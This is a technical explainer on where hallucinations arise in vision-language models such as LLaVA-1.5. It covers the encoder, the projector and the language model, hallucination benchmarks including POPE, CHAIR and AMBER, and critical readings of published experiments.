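# Training only the projector and adapters of a vision-language model while its language model stays frozen: costs and trade-offs for reducing hallucination

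## The parts of a vision-language model and how its hallucinations are measured

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. Most open models join an existing image encoder to an existing language model through a much smaller network, the projector. Vision-language models often describe things that are not in the image, which researchers call hallucination. This matters when people have to rely on the description, as blind users of captioning software do. Some methods for reducing hallucination retrain the language model, which holds nearly all the weights. Others leave the language model unchanged and train only the projector or a small added module. Training only the small parts takes less computation, but how much it can reduce hallucination depends on where in the model the errors arise.

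Papers also call vision-language models large multimodal models, multimodal large language models (MLLMs) or large vision-language models (LVLMs). The terms mean the same thing here.

### From picture to answer

*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA-1.5, an open model that became a common test bed for work on hallucination. *Hallucination Mitigation for Large Vision-Language Models via Implicit Feature Stabilization* (Sarker, Sultan and colleagues, 2026) still includes it among its base models. The smaller version, LLaVA-1.5-7B, shows how the parts fit together. Suppose a user gives it a photograph of a man reading a book on a couch, with a brown dog beside him, a cup on the armrest and a television in the corner, and asks what is in the picture.

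The photograph first goes to the image encoder, a version of CLIP trained on 400 million image-text pairs to match pictures with captions. The encoder divides a 336-by-336-pixel image into a 24-by-24 grid of 576 squares, each 14 by 14 pixels. Its 24 layers turn each square into a feature vector of 1,024 numbers. *Imp* (Shao, Yu and colleagues, 2024), a study of small vision-language models derived from LLaVA-1.5, gives the encoder's size as 0.3 billion weights.

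The projector then converts each feature vector into a visual token, a vector of 4,096 numbers, the same length as the language model's word vectors. It multiplies the feature vector by one matrix, applies a smooth nonlinear function called GELU, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The first matrix has 1,024 × 4,096 weights and the second has 4,096 × 4,096, for a total of about 21 million. The projector handles each square separately, so only the encoder and the language model can combine information from different parts of the picture. Some other models, such as BLIP-2, use a larger projector called a Q-Former.

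*From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026) describes the language model, Vicuna-7B, as having about 7 billion weights in 32 layers. The model receives the 576 visual tokens and the tokens of the question as a single sequence, and it processes the visual tokens as if they were words. The output layer then multiplies the final internal state by a matrix with one row for each of the 32,000 word pieces in the vocabulary, which gives every word piece a score. This matrix has about 131 million weights, which are included in the 7 billion. The model adds one of the high-scoring pieces to the answer and repeats the computation for the next piece.

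No step in this loop checks the chosen word against the photograph. The scores depend on both the visual tokens and the words so far. After "a man on a couch with a cup and a", the word "remote" may score well because it often appears in such sentences. This tendency to favor words that usually come next, whatever the image shows, is called the language prior.

### The two training stages

The usual recipe goes back to *Visual Instruction Tuning*, in which Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) trained the first LLaVA in two stages. Both stages raise the probability of a correct answer given an image and an instruction. This probability is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, each conditioned on the image, the instruction and the tokens before it. The stages differ in which weights may change.

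| Part of LLaVA-1.5-7B | Weights | Stage 1: 558,000 image-caption pairs | Stage 2: 665,000 instruction examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image encoder | about 0.3 billion | frozen | frozen |
| Projector | about 21 million | trained | trained |
| Language model, with output layer | about 7 billion | frozen | trained |

A frozen part is still used in the computation, but training does not update its weights. In the first stage, the error signal therefore still has to travel back through all 32 layers of the language model to reach the projector. The first LLaVA's projector was a single matrix, and its paper, "Visual Instruction Tuning", compares this stage to training a visual tokenizer that suits the frozen language model. The second stage, which takes about three times as long, teaches the model to answer varied questions and follow instructions.

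Full fine-tuning updates every weight of the language model. Other methods train fewer weights. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes a weight matrix and adds the product of two thin trainable matrices to it. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, LoRA at rank 128 trains about 1 million weights instead of 16.8 million. *SVIT* (2023), which trained the LLaVA architecture on a larger set of instructions, allows either LoRA or full fine-tuning in the second stage. An adapter is a small trainable network inserted into a frozen one or placed beside it. A virtual token is a trainable vector that occupies a position in the model's input as a word would, but doesn't correspond to any word.

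The first stage is often called feature alignment, where "alignment" means matching image features to the vectors that the language model can use, not making an AI system's goals safe. Some papers on hallucination also use the word for training on human preferences, so readers can't tell from "alignment" in a title which part of the model the method changes.

### Three kinds of hallucination

A hallucination is text that contradicts the image or has no support in it. Researchers commonly divide hallucinations by what the text gets wrong, and the photograph of the man on the couch can supply an example of each kind:

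- An object hallucination names something absent, such as a remote control on the couch.
- An attribute hallucination gives a real object a wrong property, such as a black coat for the brown dog. Wrong counts and wrong actions belong here too.
- A relation hallucination links real objects wrongly, for instance by putting the dog on the man's lap.

Most of the measurements concern objects, because a program can check them against a list.

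### Yes/no questions: POPE

Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, built POPE, which asks whether a given object is in the image. They took 500 images from COCO, a large collection of photographs with labelled objects, and wrote six questions for each, three about objects that are present and three about absent ones. The absent objects come from one of three procedures:

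- **Random** questions use any absent object. For the photograph above, one might ask about a zebra.
- **Popular** questions use the objects most frequent in the whole dataset, for example a chair.
- **Adversarial** questions use the objects that most often appear together with what is really there. A remote control would be a natural choice for a scene with a couch and a television.

Each setting has 3,000 questions. Later papers often use an extended version that adds images from the A-OKVQA and GQA datasets, for a total of 27,000 questions (*Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection*, 2025).

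The main score on POPE is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) and recall (the share of present objects that get a "yes"). A model that answers "yes" to everything has a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, which gives it an F1 of 66.7. Li and colleagues measured that score for MultiModal-GPT, an early model that almost always answered "yes". LLaVA-1.5-7B reaches 87.3 on random, 86.1 on popular and 84.2 on adversarial questions. An improvement of two or three points is therefore a larger share of the available range than it looks.

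Researchers disagree about whether short answers predict what a model writes in a long description. Li and colleagues found that of 1,445 objects to which MiniGPT-4 answered "no", only 5 appeared in its captions. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, concluded that yes/no questions reflect long, open-ended answers poorly, and left such questions out of their evaluation. The two findings are compatible because a model's short answer and caption can agree that a dog is present while the caption is wrong about what the dog is doing, and POPE has no questions about that.

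### Counting errors in captions: CHAIR

CHAIR is older than the current generation of models. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, designed it for captions of COCO images. A program extracts the object words from a caption, maps synonyms onto COCO's 80 object categories ("player" becomes "person") and compares them with the objects known to be in the image. To decide what is there, it uses both COCO's labels and the captions that people wrote, because either source alone misses objects and inflates the error rate. Two figures come out:

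- CHAIRi, at object level, is the number of hallucinated objects divided by the number of all objects mentioned.
- CHAIRs, at caption level, is the number of captions with at least one hallucinated object divided by the number of all captions.

Lower is better for both. Neither accounts for what a caption leaves out. Coverage reflects these omissions by measuring the share of objects in the image that the caption mentions. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) reports the same quantity as recall.

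The photograph contains six objects from COCO's list: person, book, couch, dog, cup and television. Here are two invented captions for it.

| Caption | Objects mentioned | Absent from the image | CHAIRi | Counts as hallucinated for CHAIRs | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A man reads a book on a couch beside his dog, with a cup and a remote within reach." | 6 | remote | 1/6 = 16.7% | yes | 5/6 = 83.3% |
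| "A man sits on a couch." | 2 | none | 0/2 = 0% | no | 2/6 = 33.3% |

The second caption scores perfectly on both CHAIR metrics, even though it omits the book, the dog, the cup and the television. Most readers who wanted to know what was in the room would probably prefer the first caption.

Real models show the same effect. Li and colleagues gave the first LLaVA, with its weights unchanged, two instructions with nearly the same meaning, one for "a short caption" and one for "a brief description". With the second, the average caption length rose from 64 to 91 words, CHAIRi from 10.5% to 18.8% and CHAIRs from 32.7% to 62.7%. A training method that shortens a model's answers can therefore lower its CHAIR scores without making it use the image any better, and CHAIR scores from different prompts or length limits are not comparable.

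### AMBER, Object HalBench and MMHal-Bench

*AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) includes coverage in its benchmark. It has 1,004 images with annotations for 337 kinds of object, including background such as floor and carpet, and it needs no other AI model as a judge. In the first half of the benchmark, the model describes each image, and the descriptions are scored on four measures. CHAIR is the object-level hallucination rate, here computed for each description and then averaged. Cover is coverage, and Hal is the share of descriptions with at least one hallucinated object. For each image, annotators also listed absent objects that the scene is likely to suggest, and Cog is the share of mentioned objects that appear on that list. LLaVA-1.5-7B scores 7.8% on CHAIR, 51.0% on Cover, 36.4% on Hal and 4.2% on Cog, so its descriptions leave out about half of the annotated objects.

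When Wang and colleagues cut off descriptions at different lengths, Cover and Hal tended to rise together as the text grew. Training can also lower coverage along with hallucination. Sarker and colleagues applied CHiP, a form of preference optimisation (training a model to favour the better of two answers), to the newer LLaVA-1.6-7B. CHAIR on AMBER fell from 8.3% to 3.9%, and Cover fell from 61.0% to 55.4%. Some of the drop in hallucination may come from the model saying less, but the drop is too large for that to explain all of it.

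The second half of AMBER consists of about 14,000 yes/no questions on the existence, attributes and relations of objects. The relation questions ask only whether two objects are in direct contact. LLaVA-1.5 has an F1 of 83.3 on existence, 64.6 on attributes and 65.6 on relations, which suggests that benchmarks limited to object existence understate hallucination. These scores are not comparable with POPE's because AMBER treats "no" as the positive class, so a model that always answers "yes" would have a recall of zero.

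Object HalBench applies the idea of CHAIR to long descriptions. The version by Yu and colleagues uses eight prompts to get detailed descriptions of COCO images. It measures the share of responses that contain a hallucination and the share of object mentions that are hallucinated. Yu and colleagues report 46.3% and 22.6% for LLaVA-1.5, and Sarker and colleagues report 11.1% and 6.3% for the more recent Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct.

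MMHal-Bench, introduced by Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, replaces the fixed list of objects with 96 open questions of eight types, including attributes, counting, spatial relations and objects that are not in the image. GPT-4 grades the answers without seeing the image, using a list of the objects in it and a reference answer written by a person. Sun and colleagues found that its grades matched human ones 94% of the time. Other researchers have trusted these grades less. *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (2024) describes a manual check of wins and losses that recurred across experiments, in which the researchers disagreed with about 20% of the scores. Some correct answers had been scored as hallucinations, and some hallucinations had been missed. Yu and colleagues used human annotators instead of GPT-4 to measure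 the hallucination rate. The benchmark also has so few questions that a hallucination rate near 50% has a standard error of about five percentage points.

Baseline scores also need care. Sarker and colleagues list LLaVA-1.5-7B among the models they reran, but its scores on Object HalBench, its hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench (52.1%) and its four description scores on AMBER match, to the decimal, scores published in 2023. Yu and colleagues, who published the 52.1%, appear to have used the 13B version, because they list its accuracy on VQAv2, a standard question-answering test, as 80.0, which is the 13B model's score; the 7B model's is 78.5. Human annotators also graded the responses behind the 52.1%, whereas GPT-4 graded those behind the 18.75% that Sarker and colleagues report after their own training. If Sarker and colleagues reused the older figure, part of the drop from 52.1% to 18.75%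 reflects the change of judge.

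## Evidence that the image encoder or the projector is at fault

When LLaVA-1.5 reports a remote control on a couch where there is none, the error may have started in any of the model's three main parts. The image encoder's features may not distinguish a remote from the book next to it. The projector may lose that difference. Or the visual tokens may carry the difference, but the language model still writes "remote". Retraining the projector is the obvious repair if the projector loses the difference, but it is a poor one if the encoder never recorded it.

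Jing, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested each part of LLaVA-1.5 separately in *A Comprehensive Analysis for Visual Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*. They concluded that the encoder and projector cause hallucinations and the language model does not. Their measurements are useful, but several fit other explanations equally well.

### A list of objects instead of the image

To test the language model, Jing and colleagues replaced the image with a written list of objects from the picture's COCO labels, followed by the usual POPE question. For the photograph of the man on the couch, the prompt would list the six objects in it and then ask whether there is a remote. They ran the test on the original Vicuna and on the copy inside LLaVA, whose weights instruction tuning had changed. They also wrote a set of yes/no questions about attributes and relations, called QA-VisualGenome,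 and included the attributes and relations in the list for those questions.

| Input and model | POPE random | POPE popular | POPE adversarial | Attributes | Relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 87.4% | 86.6% | 85.1% | 64.7% | 67.6% |
| List, original Vicuna-7B | 92.7% | 92.7% | 93.0% | 57.2% | 79.5% |
| List, Vicuna-7B from LLaVA | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.7% | 68.3% | 63.2% |

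POPE scores rise from 85–87% to almost 100% when the model is given a written list of the objects in the image. Jing and colleagues take this as a sign that the encoder or the projector is the main cause of hallucination. The rise does show that the language model can answer when the facts are in words. But the list and POPE's answer key come from the same COCO labels, so the model only has to check whether a word occurs in a short list. The test can't distinguish a language model that handles words perfectly but visual tokens badly from a sound language model behind a faulty encoder, because both would produce the same scores.

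The other two columns suggest that the language model is at fault. Even with the correct attributes and relations written in the prompt, LLaVA's Vicuna-7B scored only 68.3% on attributes and 63.2% on relations, and its relation score was lower than with the image. This test does not use the encoder or projector, so the remaining errors come from the language model or from noise in the questions. The original Vicuna-7B scored 79.5% on relations, which suggests that instruction tuning made the model worse at using this kind of text. LLaVA's larger Vicuna-13B scored 75.4% on attributes and 84.3% on relations.

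### CLIP's own matching errors

CLIP also has a text encoder, which turns a caption into a vector comparable with the image's, so Jing and colleagues could test the image encoder without a projector or a language model. For each image they wrote two sentences of the form "There is a dog in the image", one with a real object and one with an absent object, and checked which CLIP scored higher. CLIP chose correctly in 83.3% of cases for random POPE objects, 87.3% for popular ones and 86.0% for adversarial ones. Its accuracy was only 61.6% on attributes and 60.2% on relations, where guessing would give 50%. In one example, CLIP gave "a bed is in the image" a probability of 82% against 18% for "a bird is in the image", and LLaVA also reported the nonexistent bed.

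LLaVA-1.5-13B, however, answers 91.3% of the random questions correctly, although it gets its image features from CLIP. Jing and colleagues attribute this to LLaVA's training on varied questions. Another reason is that CLIP's score compares one summary vector for the whole image with one vector from its text encoder, while LLaVA receives 576 image feature vectors and doesn't use CLIP's text encoder. The language model may also do some of the visual processing. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues disabled parts of the self-attention in three CLIP-based models. They found that CLIP's features give the language model semantic information it can use directly, and that the language model can make up for some of the features' weaknesses.

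Liu, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating and Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Pretrained Vision-Language (CLIP) Models*, built a harder matching test called OHD-Caps, which pairs each of 1,500 test images with one correct caption and 27 wrong ones. For 21 of the wrong captions, GPT-4 inserted one to three absent objects, selected by the random, popular and adversarial procedures used in POPE. For the other six, GPT-4 removed or altered something in the correct caption. CLIP ViT-L/14 scored the correct caption highest for 19.0% of the images, and the higher-resolution version in LLaVA-1.5 did so for 23.3%. Random choice would give 3.6%. The largest SigLIP encoder, a newer relative of CLIP, reached 39.6%, and BLIP-2 reached 48.7%.

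Liu, Ji and colleagues blame CLIP's original training. The wrong captions in that training belong to other pictures, so CLIP can usually reject them without registering any detail. They therefore continued the training with harder examples, using the loss

L = −log [ exp(I·T⁺/τ) / Σ exp(I·T/τ) ],

where I is the image vector, T⁺ is the vector of the correct caption and τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss separates the scores. The sum runs over the correct caption, the captions of other images and the new captions with inserted or missing objects. Two further terms enforce minimum gaps between the scores of these groups. After training on 16,000 images, the encoder from LLaVA-1.5 chose the correct caption 88.8% of the time.

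The 19% figure sounds worse than it is. If the 27 comparisons were independent, a model that won each one 94% of the time would win all 27 for only 19% of the images. A more serious objection is that the score may fail to use what the image vector contains. Oh and Hwang (2025), in *Vision-Encoders (Already) Know What They See*, left the encoder unchanged and altered only the scoring. Their F-CLIPScore averages the score of the whole caption s with the scores of its N nouns:

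F-CLIPScore(s) = [CLIPScore(s) + CLIPScore(n₁) + … + CLIPScore(n_N)] / (N + 1).

A caption that adds a tennis racket now gets a separate low score for "racket". Accuracy on OHD-Caps rose from 22.6% to 62.2% on both the COCO and the Flickr30k images, and from 12.4% to 46.6% on NoCaps, a set with less familiar objects. Both scores use the same image vectors, so the vectors must have contained much of the information that the plain score missed.

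Encoders trained on OHD-Caps still do better, scoring 84–89% in Oh and Hwang's own runs. Part of that advantage may lie in the text encoder. Oh and Hwang compared CLIP's vectors before and after training. The image vectors shifted about equally whether or not CLIP had originally chosen the right caption, while the text vectors changed differently for correct and hallucinated captions. LLaVA has no text encoder, so it can't benefit from an improved one. Liu, Ji and colleagues' learning curve also suggests that the information was already there before training. With 160 training images, CLIP ViT-L/14 rose from about 20% to about 60%, and so few images can hardly have taught it to recognize objects from scratch.

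In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) compared CLIP's counting accuracy with that of a linear probe on its image features. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal states to test what information they hold. On a diagnostic set of images with one to four objects, the probe counted correctly 93.5% of the time, while CLIP, which can only answer by matching the image against written options, reached 49.0%. Poor matching is therefore weak evidence that the features lack the information needed to answer.

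Oh and Hwang's evidence for a full vision-language model is much weaker. They trained LLaVA's projector on captions filtered with F-CLIPScore, and POPE accuracy rose from 50.6% without filtering to 55.5% at the best of five settings. The other four settings gave 50.1–51.8%, and guessing gives 50%. The journal version, *Do Vision Encoders Truly Explain Object Hallucination?* (2026), limits the argument mainly to choosing among captions and says only that the encoder's capacity isn't necessarily a major obstacle there.

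### What gets through the projector

For the projector, Jing and colleagues asked whether its output holds as much usable information as its input. They used a quantity called V-information,

I(Φ → Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | Φ),

where Y is a label such as "dog" and Φ stands for the features. H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label without the features. H(Y | Φ) is the uncertainty that remains when the best classifier of a chosen type, here a linear probe, can use them. If the projector loses nothing that such a probe can use, I is the same before and after projection. In practice they compared the accuracy of probes on the two sides of the projector in LLaVA-13B. Accuracy fell from 96.27% to 96.15% on CIFAR-10, from 81.78% to 81.02% on CIFAR-100 and from 71.97% to 70.83% on ImageNet, three standard sets for image classification. The largest relative loss is 1.6%.

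Jing and colleagues then compared projected images with the word vectors of their captions. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones, was only 0.03 to 0.06 across three caption datasets and both model sizes. They conclude that the projector preserves visual information but matches it poorly to text, and that this mismatch may cause hallucination.

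The measurement doesn't establish this conclusion. The model may not need an image's vectors to match its caption's closely, even though matching vectors would work as well as the caption. LLaVA's second training stage adapts the language model to visual tokens wherever they lie in the embedding space, and the model answers 85–87% of POPE questions correctly despite the low similarity. The averages also don't show whether similarity is lower for the images on which the model hallucinates. When Jing and colleagues trained the projector to raise the similarity, object hallucination scores hardly changed.

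*Lost in Embeddings* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger changes across the projector. For each image, the study found the most similar images in a dataset using the encoder's features, then again using the projected features. The two sets overlapped by around 50% for LLaVA and Idefics2, another open model, but by only about 10% for Qwen2.5-VL. These changes did not always make search results worse. In a search for photographs of the same bird species, the share of queries with a correct result among the first five fell from 21.8% to 17.2% across LLaVA's projector, but rose from 11.7% to 26.4% across Qwen2.5-VL's. The small losses in the probe test are compatible with the large changes in similar images, since a probe is trained to pick out the directions in the feature space that matter, while a nearest-neighbor search gives every direction equal weight.

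Li, Tang and colleagues also trained a network to reconstruct the encoder's features from the visual tokens. A badly reconstructed image patch may mean that the projector discarded something, though they note that the network they trained could also be at fault. In one photograph, LLaVA misread the fifth number as 18, and several of the worst-reconstructed patches lay on the correct digit, 8. Across a set of questions with marked answer regions, LLaVA was less accurate when the reconstruction error in those regions was larger. Its errors were only weakly linked to poor captions, with a rank correlation of −0.08 on COCO and −0.10 on Flickr30k, and Qwen2.5-VL showed no clear link. LLaVA's projector makes each vector longer, so its output size doesn't force it to discard anything. Idefics2's projector reduces 576 vectors to 64, and its reconstruction errors were more strongly linked to poor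 captions.

The probes of Chandhok and colleagues cover LLaVA-1.5-7B from the encoder to the written answer:

| Task | Probe after the encoder | Probe after the projector | Written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common objects | 98.0% | 97.5% | 93.6% |
| Dog breeds and bird species | 92.1% | 88.0% | 27.3% |
| Counting from one to four | 93.0% | 94.0% | 81.0% |

The projector loses at most about four points, and the large losses come after it. *Vision language models are blind* (2024) reports a similar result for two simple tasks that vision-language models struggle with, one about a pair of circles and one about counting where two lines cross. In two small open models, probes before and after the projector reached at least 99.47%. Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, in *Hidden in plain sight*, found that models often answer vision-centric questions at chance level even though their encoders hold the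 right representations.

These comparisons favor the probes somewhat, because a probe trains on labelled examples of the exact task and the full model doesn't. Only 0.17% of LLaVA's instruction examples concern dog breeds, so the model had little opportunity to learn which features go with which breed name. A gap in accuracy between a probe and the model's written answers can also come from a bias in the output, such as a preference for one option. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) points out that a gap is not evidence of a deeper failure if recalibrating the output closes it.

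Questions about spatial arrangement are an exception. Chandhok and colleagues found that probes did poorly on them both after the encoder and after the projector, and they call for better encoders. But their probes average the features of all patches, which removes much of the information about where things are, so the encoder may capture spatial arrangement better than these results suggest.

### An object detector on the same encoder

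In *From Pixels to Tokens*, which introduced a virtual-token method called PATCH, Shang, Yang and colleagues (2024) looked for the source of errors in MiniGPT-v2, another open vision-language model. They attached a pretrained detection head to the model's image encoder. The head converts the encoder's features into object names and bounding boxes without using the projector or the language model. They then compared the detector with the full model on 3,000 POPE questions.

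| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector right | 2,396 | 308 | 2,704 |
| Detector wrong | 105 | 191 | 296 |
| Total | 2,501 | 499 | 3,000 |

Shang and colleagues count every disagreement between the detector and the model as a hallucination. The detector was right in 308 of these 413 cases, or 74.6%. They conclude that the encoder extracts accurate features but the projector fails to connect them to the language model. However, the 413 cases include 105 questions that the model answered correctly and exclude 191 that both the model and the detector got wrong. The detector was right on 62% of the model's 499 wrong answers.

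The table also contains some evidence that the encoder is at fault. The model was wrong on 11% of the questions that the detector got right and on 65% of those that the detector got wrong. If their errors were unrelated, the model and the detector would both have been wrong on about 49 questions, not 191. The encoder's features are probably poor for some images, but tiny objects and wrong labels could produce the same pattern.

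Most of the 499 errors were missed objects rather than invented ones. MiniGPT-v2's precision of 88.0% and recall of 77.3% imply that it denied about 341 objects that were present and affirmed about 158 that were absent. The 62% covers both kinds of error and may not hold for invented objects alone. The detector also has an advantage on invented objects, because it is right whenever it finds nothing.

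Even the 308 cases don't show that the projector is at fault. The detection head takes its input before the projector, so a correct detection followed by a wrong answer suggests only that something went wrong after the encoder, in either the projector or the language model. The head's own training may also let it get more out of the features than the rest of MiniGPT-v2 can. Telling whether the projector or the language model is at fault would require testing the visual tokens after the projector on the same questions. Nobody has done this for these 308 cases, but the probes on LLaVA found little loss at that point, which makes the projector the less likely cause.

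Shang and colleagues also wrote the detected objects and their positions into the prompt, and accuracy rose from 83.3% to 88.8%. This result is ambiguous in the same way as the list test of Jing and colleagues, because the text bypasses the projector but is also the form of input that the language model handles best. The new score is close to the detector's own 90.1%, as one would expect if the model mostly copied the detections.

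### An improved encoder in a full model

If the encoder causes hallucinations, a better encoder should reduce them. Liu, Ji and colleagues replaced the CLIP encoder in LLaVA-1.5 with the version they had trained on OHD-Caps and ran both training stages again, so the projector and the language model could adapt to the new features. With full fine-tuning of the language model, they obtained these results:

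| Measure | Original CLIP | CLIP trained on OHD-Caps |
|---|---|---|
| POPE F1, COCO images | 86.4 | 87.9 |
| POPE F1, Flickr30k images | 79.2 | 82.7 |
| POPE F1, NoCaps images | 80.2 | 82.0 |
| AMBER yes/no questions, F1 | 77.2 | 84.9 |
| Captions with a hallucinated object (CHAIRs) | 56.4% | 55.0% |
| Hallucinated share of objects mentioned (CHAIRi) | 14.9% | 14.5% |
| Coverage in the same captions | 79.1% | 79.2% |

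The encoder's accuracy on OHD-Caps rose from 23% to 89%, but the full model's captions barely improved. The full model gained mostly on yes/no questions, where it answered "yes" less often. On Flickr30k, the new encoder reduced the model's strong tendency to say "yes", from 73.1% of answers to 56.8%, where 50% would be correct. The model also missed more objects that were present, and recall fell from 96.9% to 88.0%.

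Liu, Ji and colleagues probably misprinted the accuracy of the improved encoder on the COCO questions after full fine-tuning. They give it as 81.2%, compared with 85.4% for the original encoder, but in the same column they list a precision of 90.9% and a recall of 85.1%. Half of the questions concern objects that are present, so correct "yes" answers make up 42.6% of the total, and the precision implies that wrong "yes" answers make up another 4.3%. That leaves 45.7% for correct "no" answers and gives an accuracy of 88.3%, a gain of about three points over the original encoder. Oh and Hwang cite the drop to 81.2% as a reason to doubt that the encoder is to blame. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) repeat the figure in a comparison of methods in *Diving into Mitigating Hallucinations from a Vision Perspective for Large Vision-Language Models*.

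Other scores did fall. When Liu, Ji and colleagues used LoRA instead of full fine-tuning, accuracy on ScienceQA, a science test, fell from 69.8% to 68.0%. With full fine-tuning, coverage on AMBER's descriptions fell from 52.2% to 50.9%, although hallucinations also became rarer.

Jing and colleagues trained CLIP with nearly the same loss and saw smaller gains. Accuracy rose by 0.4 to 0.7 points on POPE's three settings and from 64.7% to 67.7% on attributes, but fell from 67.6% to 67.0% on relations. On QA-FB15K, a set of questions that require knowledge about people and famous buildings, accuracy at identifying the entity fell from 78.4% to 77.6%.

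Their other remedy kept the original encoder and changed the instruction data. They drew boxes around two objects in an image and trained the model to describe the objects' attributes and relations. This raised the attribute score to 69.0% and the relation score to 69.8%, more than the improved encoder did, while POPE scores were about the same with either remedy. The original features must therefore have held details about attributes and relations that LLaVA hadn't been using. This model's accuracy on QA-FB15K also fell, to 76.5%.

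### Comparing different encoders

Wang, Li and colleagues tested six encoders, one at a time, in a model with the LLaVA-1.5 design and Llama-3.2-3B as its language model. Besides POPE, they used AutoHallusion, which is designed to provoke hallucinations with images whose contents conflict with expectations.

| Encoder | POPE accuracy | AutoHallusion accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 87.7% | 44.3% |
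| DINOv2 | 87.7% | 41.5% |
| EVA-02 | 87.0% | 47.6% |
| ConvNeXt | 86.6% | 48.0% |
| SAM | 80.6% | 45.9% |
| Vary | 74.2% | 46.0% |

SAM was originally built to outline objects and Vary to recognize text. An encoder built for another purpose can clearly make object hallucination worse. The other four encoders differ by only about one point in POPE accuracy. DINOv2 equals CLIP even though it learned from images without captions, so an encoder doesn't need prior training on text to do well here. However, Wang, Li and colleagues trained all the weights in the second stage, and a frozen language model might have worked less well with DINOv2's features.

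The encoders rank differently on AutoHallusion, where the choice of language model matters at least as much as the choice of encoder. With CLIP as the encoder, replacing Llama-3.2-3B with Qwen2.5-3B raised accuracy from 44.3% to 53.2%, a larger difference than that between the best and worst encoders in the table. On POPE, the same replacement lowered accuracy by two points. The language model's priors probably have more influence on the answer when the image contradicts them.

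Models with different encoders also tend to make different kinds of errors. Wang, Li and colleagues built a test with ten types of hallucination, in which a model errs if it assigns a higher probability to a false caption than to the true one. The model with CLIP did well on the presence of objects, the one with DINOv2 on colors and actions, and the one with Vary on text in the image. Combining encoders helped only up to a point. Summing the features of CLIP, ConvNeXt, EVA-02 and SAM gave a POPE accuracy of 89.6%, but including DINOv2 lowered it to 88.2%. A trained module that weights six encoders according to the image reached 89.5%.

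Recent encoders still have gaps. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) reports probes of 14 frozen encoders, including SigLIP 2, DINOv2, CLIP and the encoders of ten current open models. Given two views of an object, the probes recovered counts and yes/no facts about local structure well, but they rarely got the complete answer right on two harder tasks, one of which was about how colors are distributed. These probes, too, used features averaged over all patches, so the individual patches that a language model receives may have contained some of the missing detail.

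## Evidence that the language model is at fault

The probes on LLaVA showed that its visual tokens hold information that often doesn't reach the written answer. The language model turns those tokens into the answer, and most researchers who blame it point to the language prior.

In *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded the scores that the output layer assigned to object words in a caption of an image with a remote, a bed and a person. The scores for objects absent from the image differed widely. "TV" and "laptop", which often appear with remotes, scored higher than objects that rarely do. The model will therefore sometimes write "TV" when there is no television.

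Removing the image is another way to see the prior. *NoLan* (Ren, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used a picture of Snow White with only six dwarfs, and LLaVA-1.5-13B produced the word "seven" both with the picture and without it.

Every model needs such expectations to write fluent text. Studies disagree about which part of the language model lets them override the image. Some blame the output layer, others the attention heads or the feed-forward layers.

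### Masked objects and the output layer

Li and colleagues built a benchmark called POPEv2 from 500 photographs in COCO's training set, which developers commonly use to train vision-language models. They made a copy of each photograph with one object covered by a black patch, then asked models whether the object was in each version. LLaVA-1.5-7B recognized 95.4% of the visible objects but correctly denied only 49.0% of the masked ones. LLaVA-1.6-7B correctly denied 66.2%. Among the Qwen2-VL models, the share of correct denials fell with size, from 94.2% for the 2-billion-parameter model to 64.2% for the 72-billion-parameter one. Larger language models may have stronger priors, although the small model also missed more of the visible objects.

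The patch makes these errors less clear-cut than most hallucinations. A person who saw a mother and daughter looking at a black rectangle on a table might also guess that it was a laptop.

To locate the fault, Li and colleagues trained linear probes on ordinary images and tested them on masked ones. Each probe averages the states of many tokens and predicts whether the image contains a given object. The accuracy of probes on visual tokens fell from 100% to 94.9% over the layers of the language model. In the deeper layers, probes on text tokens were more accurate than those on visual tokens. The model's own yes/no answers were right only 80.8% of the time, and they conclude that the output layer fails to use the information in the states.

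The gap of 14 points doesn't establish this. When the model answers, the output layer receives a single vector h, the final state of the last token. It decides between the two answers by

score("Yes") − score("No") = (w_yes − w_no) · h,

where w_yes and w_no are the rows of its matrix for the two words. The figure of 94.9% comes from the visual tokens, whose final states the output layer doesn't use for this answer. Visual tokens also usually come before the question, and a token can take in information only from earlier ones, so their states can't reflect which object the user is asking about. The probes on text tokens are closer to the right test. But because they average over the tokens, they can use information that never reached the last one. A fairer comparison would train the probe on h alone.

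Even a perfect probe on h would not show whether the output layer or the earlier layers are at fault. A probe can use any direction in h that separates images with a laptop from images without one, and a different direction for televisions, but the output layer has to use w_yes − w_no for every object. If the information lies along some other direction, the earlier layers may be at fault for not turning it into a yes or a no.

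The 80.8% matches none of the scores that Li and colleagues report for eleven models on POPEv2, and it is far above LLaVA-1.5-7B's 49.0% on masked objects. The probing experiment probably used a different set of questions, so the gap may be a different size on the benchmark.

Their remedy, which trains only the output layer, gives more direct evidence. LLaVA-1.5-7B's rate of correctly denying that masked objects were present rose to 84.2%, although the other scores imply that its recognition of visible objects fell to about 82%. Changing the output layer can therefore correct many of these errors, partly by making "yes" less likely in general. This might work even if the errors arise in earlier layers.

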